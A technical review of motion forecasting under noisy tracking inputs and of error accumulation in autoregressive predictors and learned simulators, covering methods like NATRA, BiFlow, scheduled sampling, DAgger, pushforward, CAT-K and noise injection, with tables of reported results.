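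According to Ettinger and colleagues, most other driving datasets treat the output of the car's own software as the truth. That software's errors then affect the recorded future as well as the history, and no predictor's measured error can fall below that noise. Ettinger and colleagues include Argoverse in this group, but Li, Li and colleagues treat it as clean in *NATRA* because its makers processed the tracks afterwards.

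### Replacing curated tracks with real ones

Trabelsi and colleagues built three related networks that forecast five seconds of motion from one second of history, using recordings published by Lyft from 20 cars on a fixed route in Palo Alto. All three take a map image with the positions of all objects at each past step. The first has no information about which earlier position belongs to which object. The second gets this information from arrows in the image that point from each past position to the object's present one, and the third gets it from an LSTM that reads each object's tracked history. The researchers then replaced the dataset's tracks with the output of a tracker that had won a competition on nuScenes. Errors are in metres.

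| Network | ADE, dataset's tracks | ADE, real tracker | FDE, dataset's tracks | FDE, real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identities | 1.379 | 1.379 | 2.577 | 2.577 |
| Identities as arrows | 1.328 | 1.478 | 2.556 | 3.013 |
| Identities through LSTM | 1.345 | 1.485 | 2.552 | 2.987 |

With the dataset's tracks, identities reduced the ADE by up to 4%. With the real tracker, they increased it by about 7% compared with using no identities. The harm was greatest for objects moving faster than 3 m/s with a neighbour within 4 metres, where tracking should help most. With the real tracker, the network with arrows had an ADE of 2.18 metres for these objects, compared with 2.06 metres for the network without identities. With the dataset's tracks, the network without identities had lost the most accuracy in these crowded scenes.

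Trabelsi and colleagues also inserted identity switches and concluded that tracking stops helping once more than 0.8% of tracks contain one. That threshold is doubtful because the switches must have affected far more forecasts than the stated rate suggests. The paper reports that long switches, inserted with a 1% chance per track, raised the LSTM network's error by 59%, or about 0.8 metres averaged over all tracks. If only 1% of tracks had been affected, each would have needed about 80 metres of extra ADE in a five-second forecast, or 40 if every switch affected two tracks. The result with the real tracker doesn't depend on the stated rate for inserted switches.

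In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2024) extend this criticism to maps. They point out that conventional predictors were developed assuming perfect maps, detection and tracking, and ask whether systems that learn perception and forecasting together are competitive with them.

### Pedestrians seen from a moving robot

*EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs pedestrian tracks containing real tracking errors with accurate records of the same paths. It uses indoor recordings in which a robot moved among pedestrians while overhead cameras filmed the same scene. Standard software detected and tracked people in the robot's video and projected their positions onto the ground. The benchmark matches each of these tracks to the corresponding manually checked path from the overhead cameras. Each of the 36,947 pairs contains a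 noisy 3.2-second history, a clean version of the same history and a clean 4.8-second future. On average, 37% of the positions in the noisy histories are invalid, and these histories are about 0.66 metres from the truth.

The best existing predictor, MoFlow, had a minADE of 0.21 metres over 20 forecasts on this data, and four others had between 0.34 and 0.82. With a single forecast, MoFlow's ADE was 0.84 metres, four times as large. Liu and colleagues compare noisy with clean histories only on an older simulated set, which renders a pedestrian's view of the five standard pedestrian scenes. On that set, MoFlow's minADE was 0.67 metres with noisy histories and about 0.20 with clean ones. The simulated histories are much less accurate than the real robot's, with errors between 1.2 and 5.7 metres depending on the scene, so this threefold increase is weak evidence about the real robot.

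The real set also has milder errors than raw tracker output. Liu and colleagues marked a position as invalid if it implied a speed of 2 m/s or more, and they dropped histories with fewer than three valid positions. Many identity switches cause a sudden jump in position, so the speed rule would turn them into gaps. Liu and colleagues have not yet measured the effect of each error type separately.

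### Cleaning the history first

One remedy is to repair the history before or during forecasting, but filling the gaps alone is not enough. When Liu and colleagues added a module that corrects only missing positions, MoFlow's minADE on the robot data rose from 0.21 to 0.26 metres. They suggest that joining corrected positions to uncorrected ones creates artificial jumps. The module did help some weaker predictors, reducing the error of one from 0.82 to 0.63.

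Their own predictor, BiFlow, learns to repair the whole history and forecast the future at the same time. A shared encoder reads the noisy positions and the flags for invalid ones. One decoder uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the clean history, and another uses it to forecast the clean future. Both decoders use flow matching, so they learn to turn random numbers into a path in small steps. The history decoder is needed only during training, to make the encoder extract the true motion.

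BiFlow reduced the error of a single forecast from MoFlow's 0.84 metres to 0.70, and the error of the best of 20 forecasts from 0.21 to 0.19. More than half of the single-forecast gain, 0.08 metres, appeared when Liu and colleagues added only the part that models interactions between people. Sharing the encoder between forecasting and repair contributed the last 0.03, so the repair task is probably not the main source of the improvement.

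NATRA puts a separate denoising network in front of an existing predictor. It needs no clean histories for training, only clean futures. Let $X$ be the noisy history, $\hat X$ the denoised one and $Y$ the true future. Besides the ordinary forecast error, training uses three losses:

- **Mutual information:** this measures how much one variable reveals about another. The denoiser minimises $\alpha I(X;\hat X)-I(\hat X;Y)$, so it should discard details of the noisy history unless they help to predict the future. Neither quantity can be computed directly, so the method minimises an estimated upper bound on $I(X;\hat X)$ and maximises an estimated lower bound on $I(\hat X;Y)$.
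- **Reconstruction:** the software hides some of the noisy positions, and the denoiser must fill them in from the rest. This keeps $\hat X$ in the shape of a real path.
- **Ranking:** the predictor makes forecasts from both histories. If $d_{\text{denoised}}$ and $d_{\text{noisy}}$ are the errors of the best forecast from each, the loss is $\max(0,\,d_{\text{denoised}}-d_{\text{noisy}}+\Delta)$, which penalises the denoiser unless its history gives a better forecast by at least the margin $\Delta$.

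Li and colleagues tested this on the five pedestrian scenes with added Gaussian noise of 0.4 metres. They describe this as 40% of walking speed, but it is about as far as a pedestrian walks between frames, which are 0.4 seconds apart. The predictor GraphTern, trained and tested on such noise, had an ADE of 0.51 metres for the best of 20 forecasts. Simple wavelet smoothing reduced this to 0.44 and NATRA to 0.40. With 0.2 metres of noise, the three errors were 0.39, 0.34 and 0.31. Most of NATRA's gain at 0.4 metres came from the reconstruction and ranking losses. When Li and colleagues added the losses one after another, mutual information reduced the error by 0.04 metres, reconstruction by 0.05 and ranking by 0.02.

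Neither NATRA's main results nor BiFlow's include clean histories, so they leave open whether the repair costs accuracy when there is nothing to repair.

### When a denoiser erases a real manoeuvre

A sudden sidestep and a measurement error can produce the same history. Suppose 2% of pedestrians step half a metre sideways at the last observed position and everyone else walks straight on. If a track shows exactly such a step, Bayes' rule gives an almost 100% chance that it is real when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, 32% at 0.2 metres and only 4% at 0.4 metres. When the standard deviation is 0.4 metres, a denoiser that minimises the average error will flatten nearly all these steps, including the real ones. If its training data were noisier than the actual sensor, it will also flatten steps that the sensor measured accurately.

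NATRA's reward for information about the future partly protects real sidesteps from being removed as noise, because they help to predict where the person goes next, but this depends on the training data containing enough of them. Noise and real movement are easy to confuse, even in Li and colleagues' own test on "real-world" noise. They fitted a cubic curve to every recorded history and took the 10% with the worst fit as the noisy ones, but abrupt stops and swerves also fit a cubic badly. NATRA reduced GraphTern's error on these tracks from 0.48 to 0.42 metres, so it did no harm on average, but the average could hide worse predictions for the few people who swerved.

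Smoothing can also make a predictor overconfident by removing signs that a track is unreliable. Da Silva Martins and colleagues had MART output an ellipse for each future position that should contain the true position 95% of the time. On raw tracks from the Oxford camera, the ellipses contained it 83% of the time. After a Kalman filter smoothed the tracks, minADE fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76 metres, but the ellipses shrank by more than half and contained the true position only 75% of the time.

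### Telling the predictor how reliable each position is

A system can pass on a doubtful position with a measure of its uncertainty instead of correcting the position. Many trackers already compute this measure as a covariance matrix, which gives the expected size and direction of the position error.

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, added the tracker's covariance matrix to the input of Trajectron++. They report that this alone did not change how uncertain the forecasts were. They attribute this to training, which maximises the likelihood of the true future and so favours an infinitely narrow distribution centred on it. They therefore added a penalty for the distance between the predicted distribution and a Gaussian that is centred on the true future and has the tracker's covariance.

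The explanation holds for a single example but not for many examples with the same input. If the true spread is $\sigma$ and the model reports $s$, the expected log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\log s-\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2},$$

which is highest at $s=\sigma$. With enough data, training should therefore teach the model to widen its forecast whenever the covariance really signals a larger error. On their pedestrian data it could hardly do so. Ivanovic and colleagues obtained the covariances there by running a linear Kalman filter over the recorded tracks. The covariance from such a filter depends on its settings and the number of updates, not on the measured positions, so it can't tell a good track from a bad one of the same length.

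Ivanovic and colleagues found that their method gave better-calibrated forecasts on real data, with little effect on accuracy. In a controlled simulation of charged particles, the original Trajectron++ had a slightly better likelihood score after 0.6 seconds than their method (−4.68 against −4.12, where lower is better), but the difference is well within the variation they report.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues build a covariance that does react to trouble. Their method goes through these steps:

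1. It compares the current track with every detection in the frame and gives each detection $k$ a weight $w_k$ that is higher for a better match.
2. It gives each detection a covariance $\Sigma_k$. Along each side of the box, the standard deviation is the length of that side divided by the square root of the detector's confidence.
3. It combines the detections' positions $\mu_k$ into one average position $\mu$ and one covariance:

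$$\Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The second sum grows when the tracker could plausibly choose between people who stand apart. For two equally good matches 1 metre apart, it adds a standard deviation of 0.5 metres along the line between them, and the average position lies midway, where nobody is standing. The first sum is crude because it ignores the detector's actual errors. It gives a box half a metre wide a standard deviation of 0.53 metres at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.91 metres at 0.3. Da Silva Martins and colleagues describe it as a cue that ranks positions by reliability, not as a calibrated estimate.

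The training method adds correlated noise to clean tracks and uses a teacher, which is a copy of the predictor trained on clean histories. The student, the predictor being trained, receives the corrupted history and its covariance and learns to match both the true future and the teacher's average forecast. It does not learn to match the teacher's confidence, because the teacher has better input. Only the student runs at deployment.

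The next table gives minADE in metres over 20 forecasts from a real tracker's output, for the Oxford camera and for VIRAT, another set of surveillance videos. SingularTrajectory is a third predictor.

| Training or preparation | VISTA, Oxford | MART, Oxford | SingularTrajectory, Oxford | VISTA, VIRAT | MART, VIRAT | SingularTrajectory, VIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
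| Clean tracks, Kalman filter at test | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Real tracker output | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Correlated noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Correlated noise and teacher | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Training on the tracker's own output did worse than training on simulated noise in every column, even though the same tracker produced the test data. This is possibly because real output has only one noisy version of each path, while simulation provides a new one every time. Da Silva Martins and colleagues also rebuilt a denoiser from the description of NATRA. On the Oxford data it scored 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65 metres, better than the Kalman filter but slightly worse than plain training on correlated noise.

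These rows don't measure the value of the uncertainty input, because all five versions had it. In a separate comparison on the Oxford data, adding the covariance to the input improved all three predictors. The improvement over clean training may be partly an artefact. The teacher's clean histories come with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the models in the top row trained with the same value, the much larger values from real detections were outside their training data, and this alone could have made their forecasts worse. Training and test data came from the same cameras, and the main results include no clean histories, so any loss of accuracy on good input remains unknown here as well.

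### Forecasting without a separate tracker

A system can avoid identity switches by never assigning identities. Trabelsi and colleagues tested a simple network of this kind, the only remedy here with scores on both kinds of input. With the dataset's tracks, its ADE was 4% higher than that of the network given identities as arrows, and with the real tracker it was 7% lower. Every condition used the same detections, so the study shows only that the network is immune to linking errors. It still depends on a detector, so jitter and missed objects could make its predictions worse.

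Other systems forecast directly from sensor data. Shi and colleagues define this approach as a single function, trained as a whole, that maps lidar, camera or radar data to future paths. Such a network can use evidence that a list of boxes leaves out, such as how few laser points hit an object. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that reverses the usual order by first detecting where objects will be and then tracing each one back to its present position. Several future detections can trace back to the same present object, giving it several forecasts. The paper reports better overall accuracy than both step-by-step pipelines and earlier joint systems.

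Ivanovic and colleagues point out that joint systems represent uncertainty about an object's position only implicitly, so engineers can't easily change it and observe how the forecast responds. Joint systems are also harder to score, because they determine which objects they forecast. If a test measures displacement only for detected objects, a system that reported nothing but parked cars would have almost no error. Peri and colleagues applied the standard forecasting scores to joint systems and found that simple baselines could exploit those scores. They proposed a form of average precision that scores detection and forecasting together.

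## Errors that build up when a predictor runs on its own output

A rollout can go wrong even when every measurement is perfect, because each step after the first starts from the predictor's own slightly wrong output. If a predictor moves a car 5 centimetres too far left at every step, after 20 steps the car is a metre off and straddles a lane line, where the training recordings contain few cars. The predictor's own errors have then caused a distribution shift in its inputs, so its next error may well be larger than 5 centimetres.

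### The error recursion

Let $x_s$ be the true state after $s$ steps, $\hat x_s$ the predicted state, $\Phi$ the true rule that turns each state into the next, and $f$ the learned rule. A state here may include several past positions. The error after one more step has two parts:

$$\lVert f(\hat x_s)-\Phi(x_s)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x_s)\rVert+\lVert f(x_s)-\Phi(x_s)\rVert.$$

The first part is the existing error, as the predictor passes it on. The second is the new error that the predictor would make from the true state. If one step multiplies an existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $e$, the error $d_s$ satisfies $d_{s+1}\le L\,d_s+e$. Starting from $d_0=0$, this gives $d_1\le e$, then $d_2\le Le+e$, and after $s$ steps

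$$d_s\;\le\;e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{s-1})=e\,\frac{L^s-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $se$ when $L=1$. With $e=0.01$ and $s=100$, the bound is about 26 for $L=1.05$, 1 for $L=1$ and about 0.2 for $L=0.95$. When $L$ is below 1, the bound never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, however long the rollout.

The actual error can be much smaller than this bound, because $L$ and $e$ are worst cases over all states and the bound assumes that every new error points in the most harmful direction. If $L=1$ and the new errors are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 100 steps is 0.1 instead of 1. Chen and Deng (2026), in *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation*, derive a similar inequality and note that the error can grow geometrically when $L>1$ but does not have to.

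A one-step test on recorded states measures $e$ but not $L$, so a predictor can do very well on it and still amplify its own errors. A small $L$ isn't enough either, since a predictor that always returns the same state has $L=0$ but is useless because its $e$ is large. If the real system drives nearby states apart, an accurate model has to do the same.

Feeding outputs back less often can reduce the build-up. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022), a paper on networks that simulate physical fields such as fluid flow, proposes predicting several time steps at once. In the example with $L=1.05$, predicting blocks of ten steps would lower the bound from 26 to about 2, if the network could predict a whole block as accurately as a single step. That assumption is optimistic, but the lower bound explains the appeal of predictors that output the entire future at once.

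### Changing what the predictor sees in training

Teacher forcing trains each step from the true previous state by minimising $\lVert f(x_t)-x_{t+1}\rVert^2$. It takes little compute, and the recorded next state is always a valid target because the input was recorded too. But it only reduces the new error $e$. Four other methods train the predictor partly on its own outputs.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced **scheduled sampling**. At every step during training, the network receives the true previous element with probability $\epsilon$ and its own output otherwise. Training starts with $\epsilon$ near 1 and gradually lowers it. No gradient flows back through the sampled outputs, and training took about as long as before. On image captioning, the method raised a standard quality score from 89.5 to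 92.1, but using the network's own outputs from the start cut the score to 49.7. Replacing true words with random ones gave 90.9, so about half of the gain did not depend on the network's own mistakes.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that scheduled sampling optimises the wrong objective, so the model need not converge to the true distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all cars begin and complete a left turn, and the other half begin and complete a right turn. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the network sometimes receives its own sampled left turn as input when the recorded target is a right turn. A quarter of the training examples with a left turn as input therefore have a right turn as the target. The network learns that a car already turning left will switch to the right 25% of the time, which never happens in the data.

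**DAgger**, short for dataset aggregation, avoids mismatched targets by asking for new ones. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it for controllers that imitate an expert:

1. Train the controller on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the controller and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
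4. Add the answers to all earlier data, retrain and repeat from step 2.

The paper reports better results than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. Step 3 is the difficult part. For a learned physics simulator, the original solver can supply the answers, but it has to be run more times. For recorded traffic, nobody knows what a driver would have done from a position the car never occupied.

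*Data as Demonstrator* trains a predictor on states from its own rollouts, with the recording as the expert that supplies the true next state as the target. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the method as an extension of DAgger to multi-step prediction. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024), Zhang, Karkus and colleagues point out that it fails when the rollout strays from the recording. If a predicted car is 2 metres to one side of its recorded path and the next step is 0.1 seconds later, reaching the target requires a sideways speed of 20 m/s.

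**A multi-step loss** runs the predictor for $r$ steps and sums the squared errors, $\sum_{k=1}^{r}\lVert\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\rVert^2$. If the gradient flows through the whole rollout, training can adjust an early step to reduce a later error. This requires $r$ evaluations in sequence and enough memory to store them all. The gradient can grow like $L^r$, so training is least stable when the predictor amplifies errors most. Where several futures are possible, a single-path predictor trained this way tends to predict their average.

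**The pushforward method**, also from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, adds a second loss, $\lVert f(\bar x_{t+1})-x_{t+2}\rVert^2$, to the usual one-step loss. Here $\bar x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$ is the predictor's own output, which training treats as a fixed input, so the gradient flows only through the last step. If it also flowed through the first step, the network could learn to make its first output easier to continue from instead of learning to correct that output. *Scalable Transformer for PDE Surrogate Modeling* (2023) describes the method as needing much less compute than standard rollout training.

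Pushforward can fail early in training, when the network's outputs are still poor. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of physics benchmarks, reports that using pushforward in every iteration failed. It instead increases the probability of using pushforward in proportion to training progress, reaching 50% at the halfway point. Adding random noise to the inputs instead of using pushforward takes even less compute, but pushforward errors more closely resemble those of a real rollout.

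### Accurate paths and the right mix of paths

Pushforward can also distort how often each outcome occurs. In *Towards Learned Simulators for Cell Migration*, Minartz, Poels and Menkovski (2022) trained a model on simulated cells that drift past pillars, passing each on the left or right with equal probability. The table gives the share of simulated cells that ended in each of three places.

| Training | Left | Centre | Right |
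|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| Pushforward | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| Multi-step loss | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| Original simulator | 23% | 50% | 27% |

Only the multi-step loss reproduced the mix. The model draws a random code at each step to determine what happens next. During training, a second network that was given the true next state chose this code, which helped keep rollouts on the recorded side of each pillar. Pushforward training had the same help, so this cannot explain why it did worse. Minartz and colleagues scored only the last step of each pushforward rollout but every step of the multi-step ones, which may explain the difference.

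### Traffic models trained on their own rollouts

Traffic has the same problem at every junction. If the recorded car turns left and the model's rollout goes straight, the recording no longer contains a sensible target for the next step. Zhang and colleagues solve this by choosing rollouts that stay near the recording. Their model treats driving as a sequence of half-second movements from a vocabulary of 2,048. Training goes through these steps:

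1. The model ranks all movements by probability, given the rollout so far.
2. From the $K$ most probable, the method picks the one that ends closest to the recorded next state, and the rollout continues from there.
3. The training target is whichever of the 2,048 movements would have ended closest to the recorded next state.

With $K=1$, the rollout follows the model's most probable movement. Raising $K$ to 2,048 keeps the rollout as close to the recording as the vocabulary allows, which amounts to teacher forcing. Zhang and colleagues call the method CAT-K, for "closest among top-K".

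In one study, researchers first trained a model with teacher forcing and then compared ways to continue training it. The test used 880 Waymo scenes, with 32 simulated eight-second futures per scene. Waymo's realism score measures how well the speeds, interactions and road positions in these futures match recorded behaviour, and higher is better.

| Further training | Realism score | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
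| None | 0.7581 | 1.315 |
| Recorded states | 0.7590 | 1.304 |
| Recorded states with small deviations | 0.7562 | 1.346 |
| Rollouts of the most probable movement | 0.6361 | 1.870 |
| CAT-K, $K=5$ | 0.7423 | 1.468 |
| CAT-K, $K=32$ | 0.7616 | 1.311 |

Training on unguided rollouts gave far worse results than teacher forcing. Compared with more teacher forcing, CAT-K with $K=32$ slightly improved the model's realism but gave a slightly worse minADE. The method took first place on Waymo's public leaderboard with a score of 0.7702, compared with 0.7591 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues got most of that improvement by tuning the teacher-forced model, which reached 0.7671 without the rollouts. The remaining 0.0031 is more than the original model family gained from a network 14 times larger. The extra training took about 26 hours on eight GPUs, after 54 hours of teacher forcing.

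The benefit was clearer when the model drove a single car. With $K=3$, the collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2% and the off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Unguided rollouts reduced collisions almost as much and gave the lowest average error, 1.18 metres against 1.31 for CAT-K, but the car left the road in 1.38% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that unguided training pulls every possible manoeuvre towards the recorded one, so the model learns to average them. An averaged path between two roads can have a small displacement error and still cross the pavement.

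Further training on rollouts has since become common in traffic simulation, but two newer papers criticise how heavily it relies on recorded data. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) argues that this reliance keeps a model from exploring other good movements. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, note that most methods pull rollouts towards recorded data without explicitly keeping them varied. Their own training objective adds a term that rewards variety.

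### The Robotic World Model audit

Error growth is easier to isolate when a robot follows recorded commands, because there is only one correct future to compare with. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a published network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. A walking policy, the program that chooses the robot's joint commands, can train in this simulator instead of on a real robot. The network takes the last 32 states and commands and predicts the next state, which has 45 numbers for the body's motion and tilt and for the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Its developers trained it on 8-step rollouts, but policies train in it on 100-step rollouts, which last 2 seconds.

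Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The released data contain ten 20-second episodes of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh compared rollout training with teacher forcing on five splits of the data, using each episode once for testing, and trained three networks per method and split. Each training set had about 8,000 steps, compared with the 6 million that the developers reported. The tests covered 20 separate stretches of 368 steps.

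In an earlier test of predictions 8 steps ahead, rollout training appeared to perform better, but Singh had counted overlapping stretches as independent evidence. Without the overlaps, the result at that horizon was inconclusive. Singh then wrote down a new rule for 368 steps before running the test, though the only evidence of that timing is Singh's own records.

At 368 steps, training on 8-step rollouts gave the lowest error on all ten episodes. The table shows the error of each one-step method divided by the error of rollout training, so values above 1 mean that the one-step method is worse.

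| One-step method | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Predicting one step per training example | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

A developer who compared these models only one step ahead would choose the wrong training method for long-horizon prediction. Teacher forcing's one-step advantage is less certain than its long-horizon disadvantage, because the advantage appeared in only six of the ten episodes. Singh trained five pairs of simple feed-forward networks and five pairs of Transformers, and the same reversal occurred in every pair. It did not occur in a fourth design, a recurrent state-space model, where teacher forcing was better at one step and no worse at 100.

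After 2 seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the position error was 0.84 metres for the teacher-forced model, 0.51 metres for the rollout-trained model and 0.45 metres for the constant-velocity baseline. By the 7.4-second mark, the rollout-trained model had become more accurate than the baseline, but the teacher-forced model had not.

### Measuring whether errors grow

Singh also measured error growth directly by starting two copies of a simulator from almost identical internal states, giving both the same commands and tracking how fast the gap between them grew or shrank. A positive rate means the gap grew.

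| Steps predicted per training example | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

A small gap grows to 3.4 times its original size in 2 seconds at a rate of +0.61 per second, and shrinks to 6% of it at −1.38. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so these rates correspond to average multipliers of 1.012 and 0.973 per step. The multipliers play the role of $L$ in the recursion, except that $L$ is a worst case and not an average. Models trained on 32-step rollouts had the highest one-step error of the settings Singh compared but the lowest error after 100 steps, so this training made each step less accurate but lowered the multiplier.

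The developers' released model does not fit this pattern. Its growth rate is +0.70, yet Singh describes its errors as low. The developers trained it on about 750 times as much data, possibly including the test episodes, and a small error per step can compensate for some growth. Its errors may also be higher than Singh's description suggests. On Singh's scale, its error after 100 steps is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for rebuilt models trained on rollouts and 0.58 for teacher-forced ones, though the test stretches were not the same.

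A negative growth rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one group of 97 simulators, 17 were worse after 100 steps than a forecast that nothing changes, and 15 of those 17 had growth rates of zero or below. Many simulators in the group were compressed copies, and compression can increase $e$ without changing $L$. For example, a model with the smallest 30% of its weights set to zero kept 90% of its advantage over the no-change forecast at one step but only 39% at 100 steps. Error at 8 steps predicted error at 100 steps much better than error at one step did (rank correlation of 0.84 versus 0.32).

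Uncertainty estimates can also miss accumulated error. A later version of the simulator makes five predictions at each step and uses their disagreement as a warning of error. Larger disagreement tended to accompany larger errors, but after 100 steps only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when 68% should have. One cause is that all five predictions start from the average of the previous five, so their separate errors never build up. Letting each prediction continue from its own output raised the figure to 33%.

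### Better prediction without better walking

Singh then trained policies inside the simulators and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot. A walking score measured how well each policy followed the commanded speed and direction without falling. The developers' own policy scored 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07. Policies trained in the released simulator scored about 0.6, while those trained in simulators Singh built from scratch either fell or stood still.

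Singh next trained 18 copies of the released simulator a little further, on data from the physics model used for the test. All 18 predicted that model better at 1 and 8 steps, yet 13 produced failing policies. Only two copies also improved at 100 steps, so this is partly the same reversal between short and long horizons. But long-horizon accuracy did not reliably predict the walking score either, with a rank correlation of 0.16 (interval −0.34 to 0.65).

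A simulator Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps was more accurate than the released one when predicting 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, but the developers' policy fell in 39% of runs inside it and in none inside the released one. A likely reason is that a policy in training tries movements that are not in the recordings. Failed policies trained in the rebuilt simulators had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did. The ten recorded episodes contained no falls, so these simulators almost never predicted one.

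Running the developers' policy inside each simulator predicted walking performance best. Ranking the 18 copies and the original by how much the simulator's five predictions disagreed during these runs gave a correlation of 0.84 with walking performance, and ranking them by how well the policy followed commands gave 0.79. But all 19 share one ancestor, so the test may only measure how far each copy has moved from the simulator that suited the policy. One author carried out the audit, which covered one robot with one gait and used no real hardware. Nobody has independently repeated it. Its evidence is fairly strong on error growth for this robot but much weaker on what makes a simulator good for training policies.

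### Streaming predictors

A predictor in a moving car has to issue new forecasts continually. Most models start afresh each time, but streaming predictors reuse their earlier forecasts. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*, collect the lanes and road users within 30 metres of each previous forecast's endpoint and feed them to the network along with the target's present surroundings. If the last forecast had a car turning right, the added input covers the crossing on that side.

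In a test on Argoverse 2, the streaming model made forecasts at 3, 4 and 5 seconds into each scene's five-second history, each using the latest three seconds, and only the last was scored. Its minADE over six forecasts was 0.66 metres and its minFDE was 1.25 metres, compared with 0.77 and 1.39 for the same basic network using all five seconds at once. Reusing endpoints alone gave 0.70 and 1.27. The rest of the improvement came from older streaming techniques that pass on the encoded scene and the earlier paths.

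Streaming also saves time. The model took 28 milliseconds per forecast, while QCNet, which refines its forecasts in several stages, took 118 milliseconds on the same hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.25 metres in the 90 milliseconds saved.

When a predictor reuses its earlier forecasts, a wrong endpoint directs the network to the wrong part of the map and may distort the next forecast. This feedback is weaker than in a rollout because new measurements arrive before every forecast. Prutsch and colleagues chained only three forecasts in their test, too few to show whether an early mistake would persist during a longer drive.

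## Why noise injection stabilises a predictor and what it costs

Training on rollouts prepares a predictor for its own errors, but every training example then needs several forecasts in sequence. Noise injection imitates those errors by adding random numbers to recorded inputs, so the predictor still trains one step at a time. The right amount of noise can make rollouts several times more accurate, but it makes single-step predictions from clean inputs less accurate.

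### Random-walk noise and the corrected target

The best-known version comes from *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020), which simulates water, sand and a sticky material called goop. Its network represents a material as up to 20,000 particles in a container about 1 unit wide. For each particle, it takes the last five velocities and the distances to nearby particles, and outputs an acceleration. Velocity here means the change in position per step, and acceleration the change in velocity per step. A fixed rule adds the acceleration to the latest velocity, then adds the new velocity to the position.

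They prepared each training example as follows:

1. Take six successive recorded positions of every particle and compute the five velocities between them.
2. For each velocity, draw a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.0003 along each axis and add it to the error of the velocity before. The errors therefore follow a random walk and grow towards the present, as errors do in a rollout.
3. Add these errors to the velocities and move the positions to match, so that each velocity is still the difference between two positions.
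4. Compute the true acceleration from the clean positions, then subtract the error in the latest velocity. The result is the training target.

The error in the latest velocity is the sum of five draws, so its standard deviation is $0.0003\sqrt5\approx0.00067$. If the oldest position is unchanged, the error in the latest position has a standard deviation of about 0.0022.

Step 4 makes the network correct the noise. Let $v$ be the latest true velocity, $n$ its error and $a$ the true acceleration. The update rule starts from $v+n$, so a network that outputs the target $a-n$ gives

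$$(v+n)+(a-n)=v+a,$$

which is the true next velocity. The error in the position, $m$, remains. The network could remove it by outputting $a-n-m$, but the next velocity would then be wrong by $-m$. With this update rule, no single acceleration can correct both. When Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues made the network correct position instead of velocity, rollouts of goop got worse. A likely reason is that this replaces the position error of 0.0022 with a velocity error of the same size, more than three times the velocity error that was there before.

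They also compared four patterns of noise on goop, adjusting each so that the latest velocity had the same error variance. One pattern disturbed only the latest velocity, another gave all five velocities the same error, and a third gave them independent errors. The fourth, a random walk, produced the best rollouts. An intermediate noise level worked best, but one-step accuracy on clean data fell as the noise increased.

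### Returning to the path or ignoring the noise

The same choice of target arises for any predictor that outputs a displacement. Let $x$ be the current state, $\delta$ the noise and $\Delta$ the true displacement to the next state. The predictor receives $x+\delta$ and adds its output to this noisy state.

| Training target | Next state if the output matches the target | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
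| Corrected, $\Delta-\delta$ | $x+\Delta$ | removed in one step |
| Uncorrected, $\Delta$ | $x+\Delta+\delta$ | carried forward unchanged |

Suppose a rollout has put a car 0.3 metres to the left of its recorded path, and the recorded car moves 1 metre straight ahead in the next step. A predictor trained on corrected targets learns to move the car 1 metre ahead and 0.3 metres to the right. A predictor trained on uncorrected targets learns to move the car 1 metre ahead regardless of the noise, so the car stays 0.3 metres to the left of the path.

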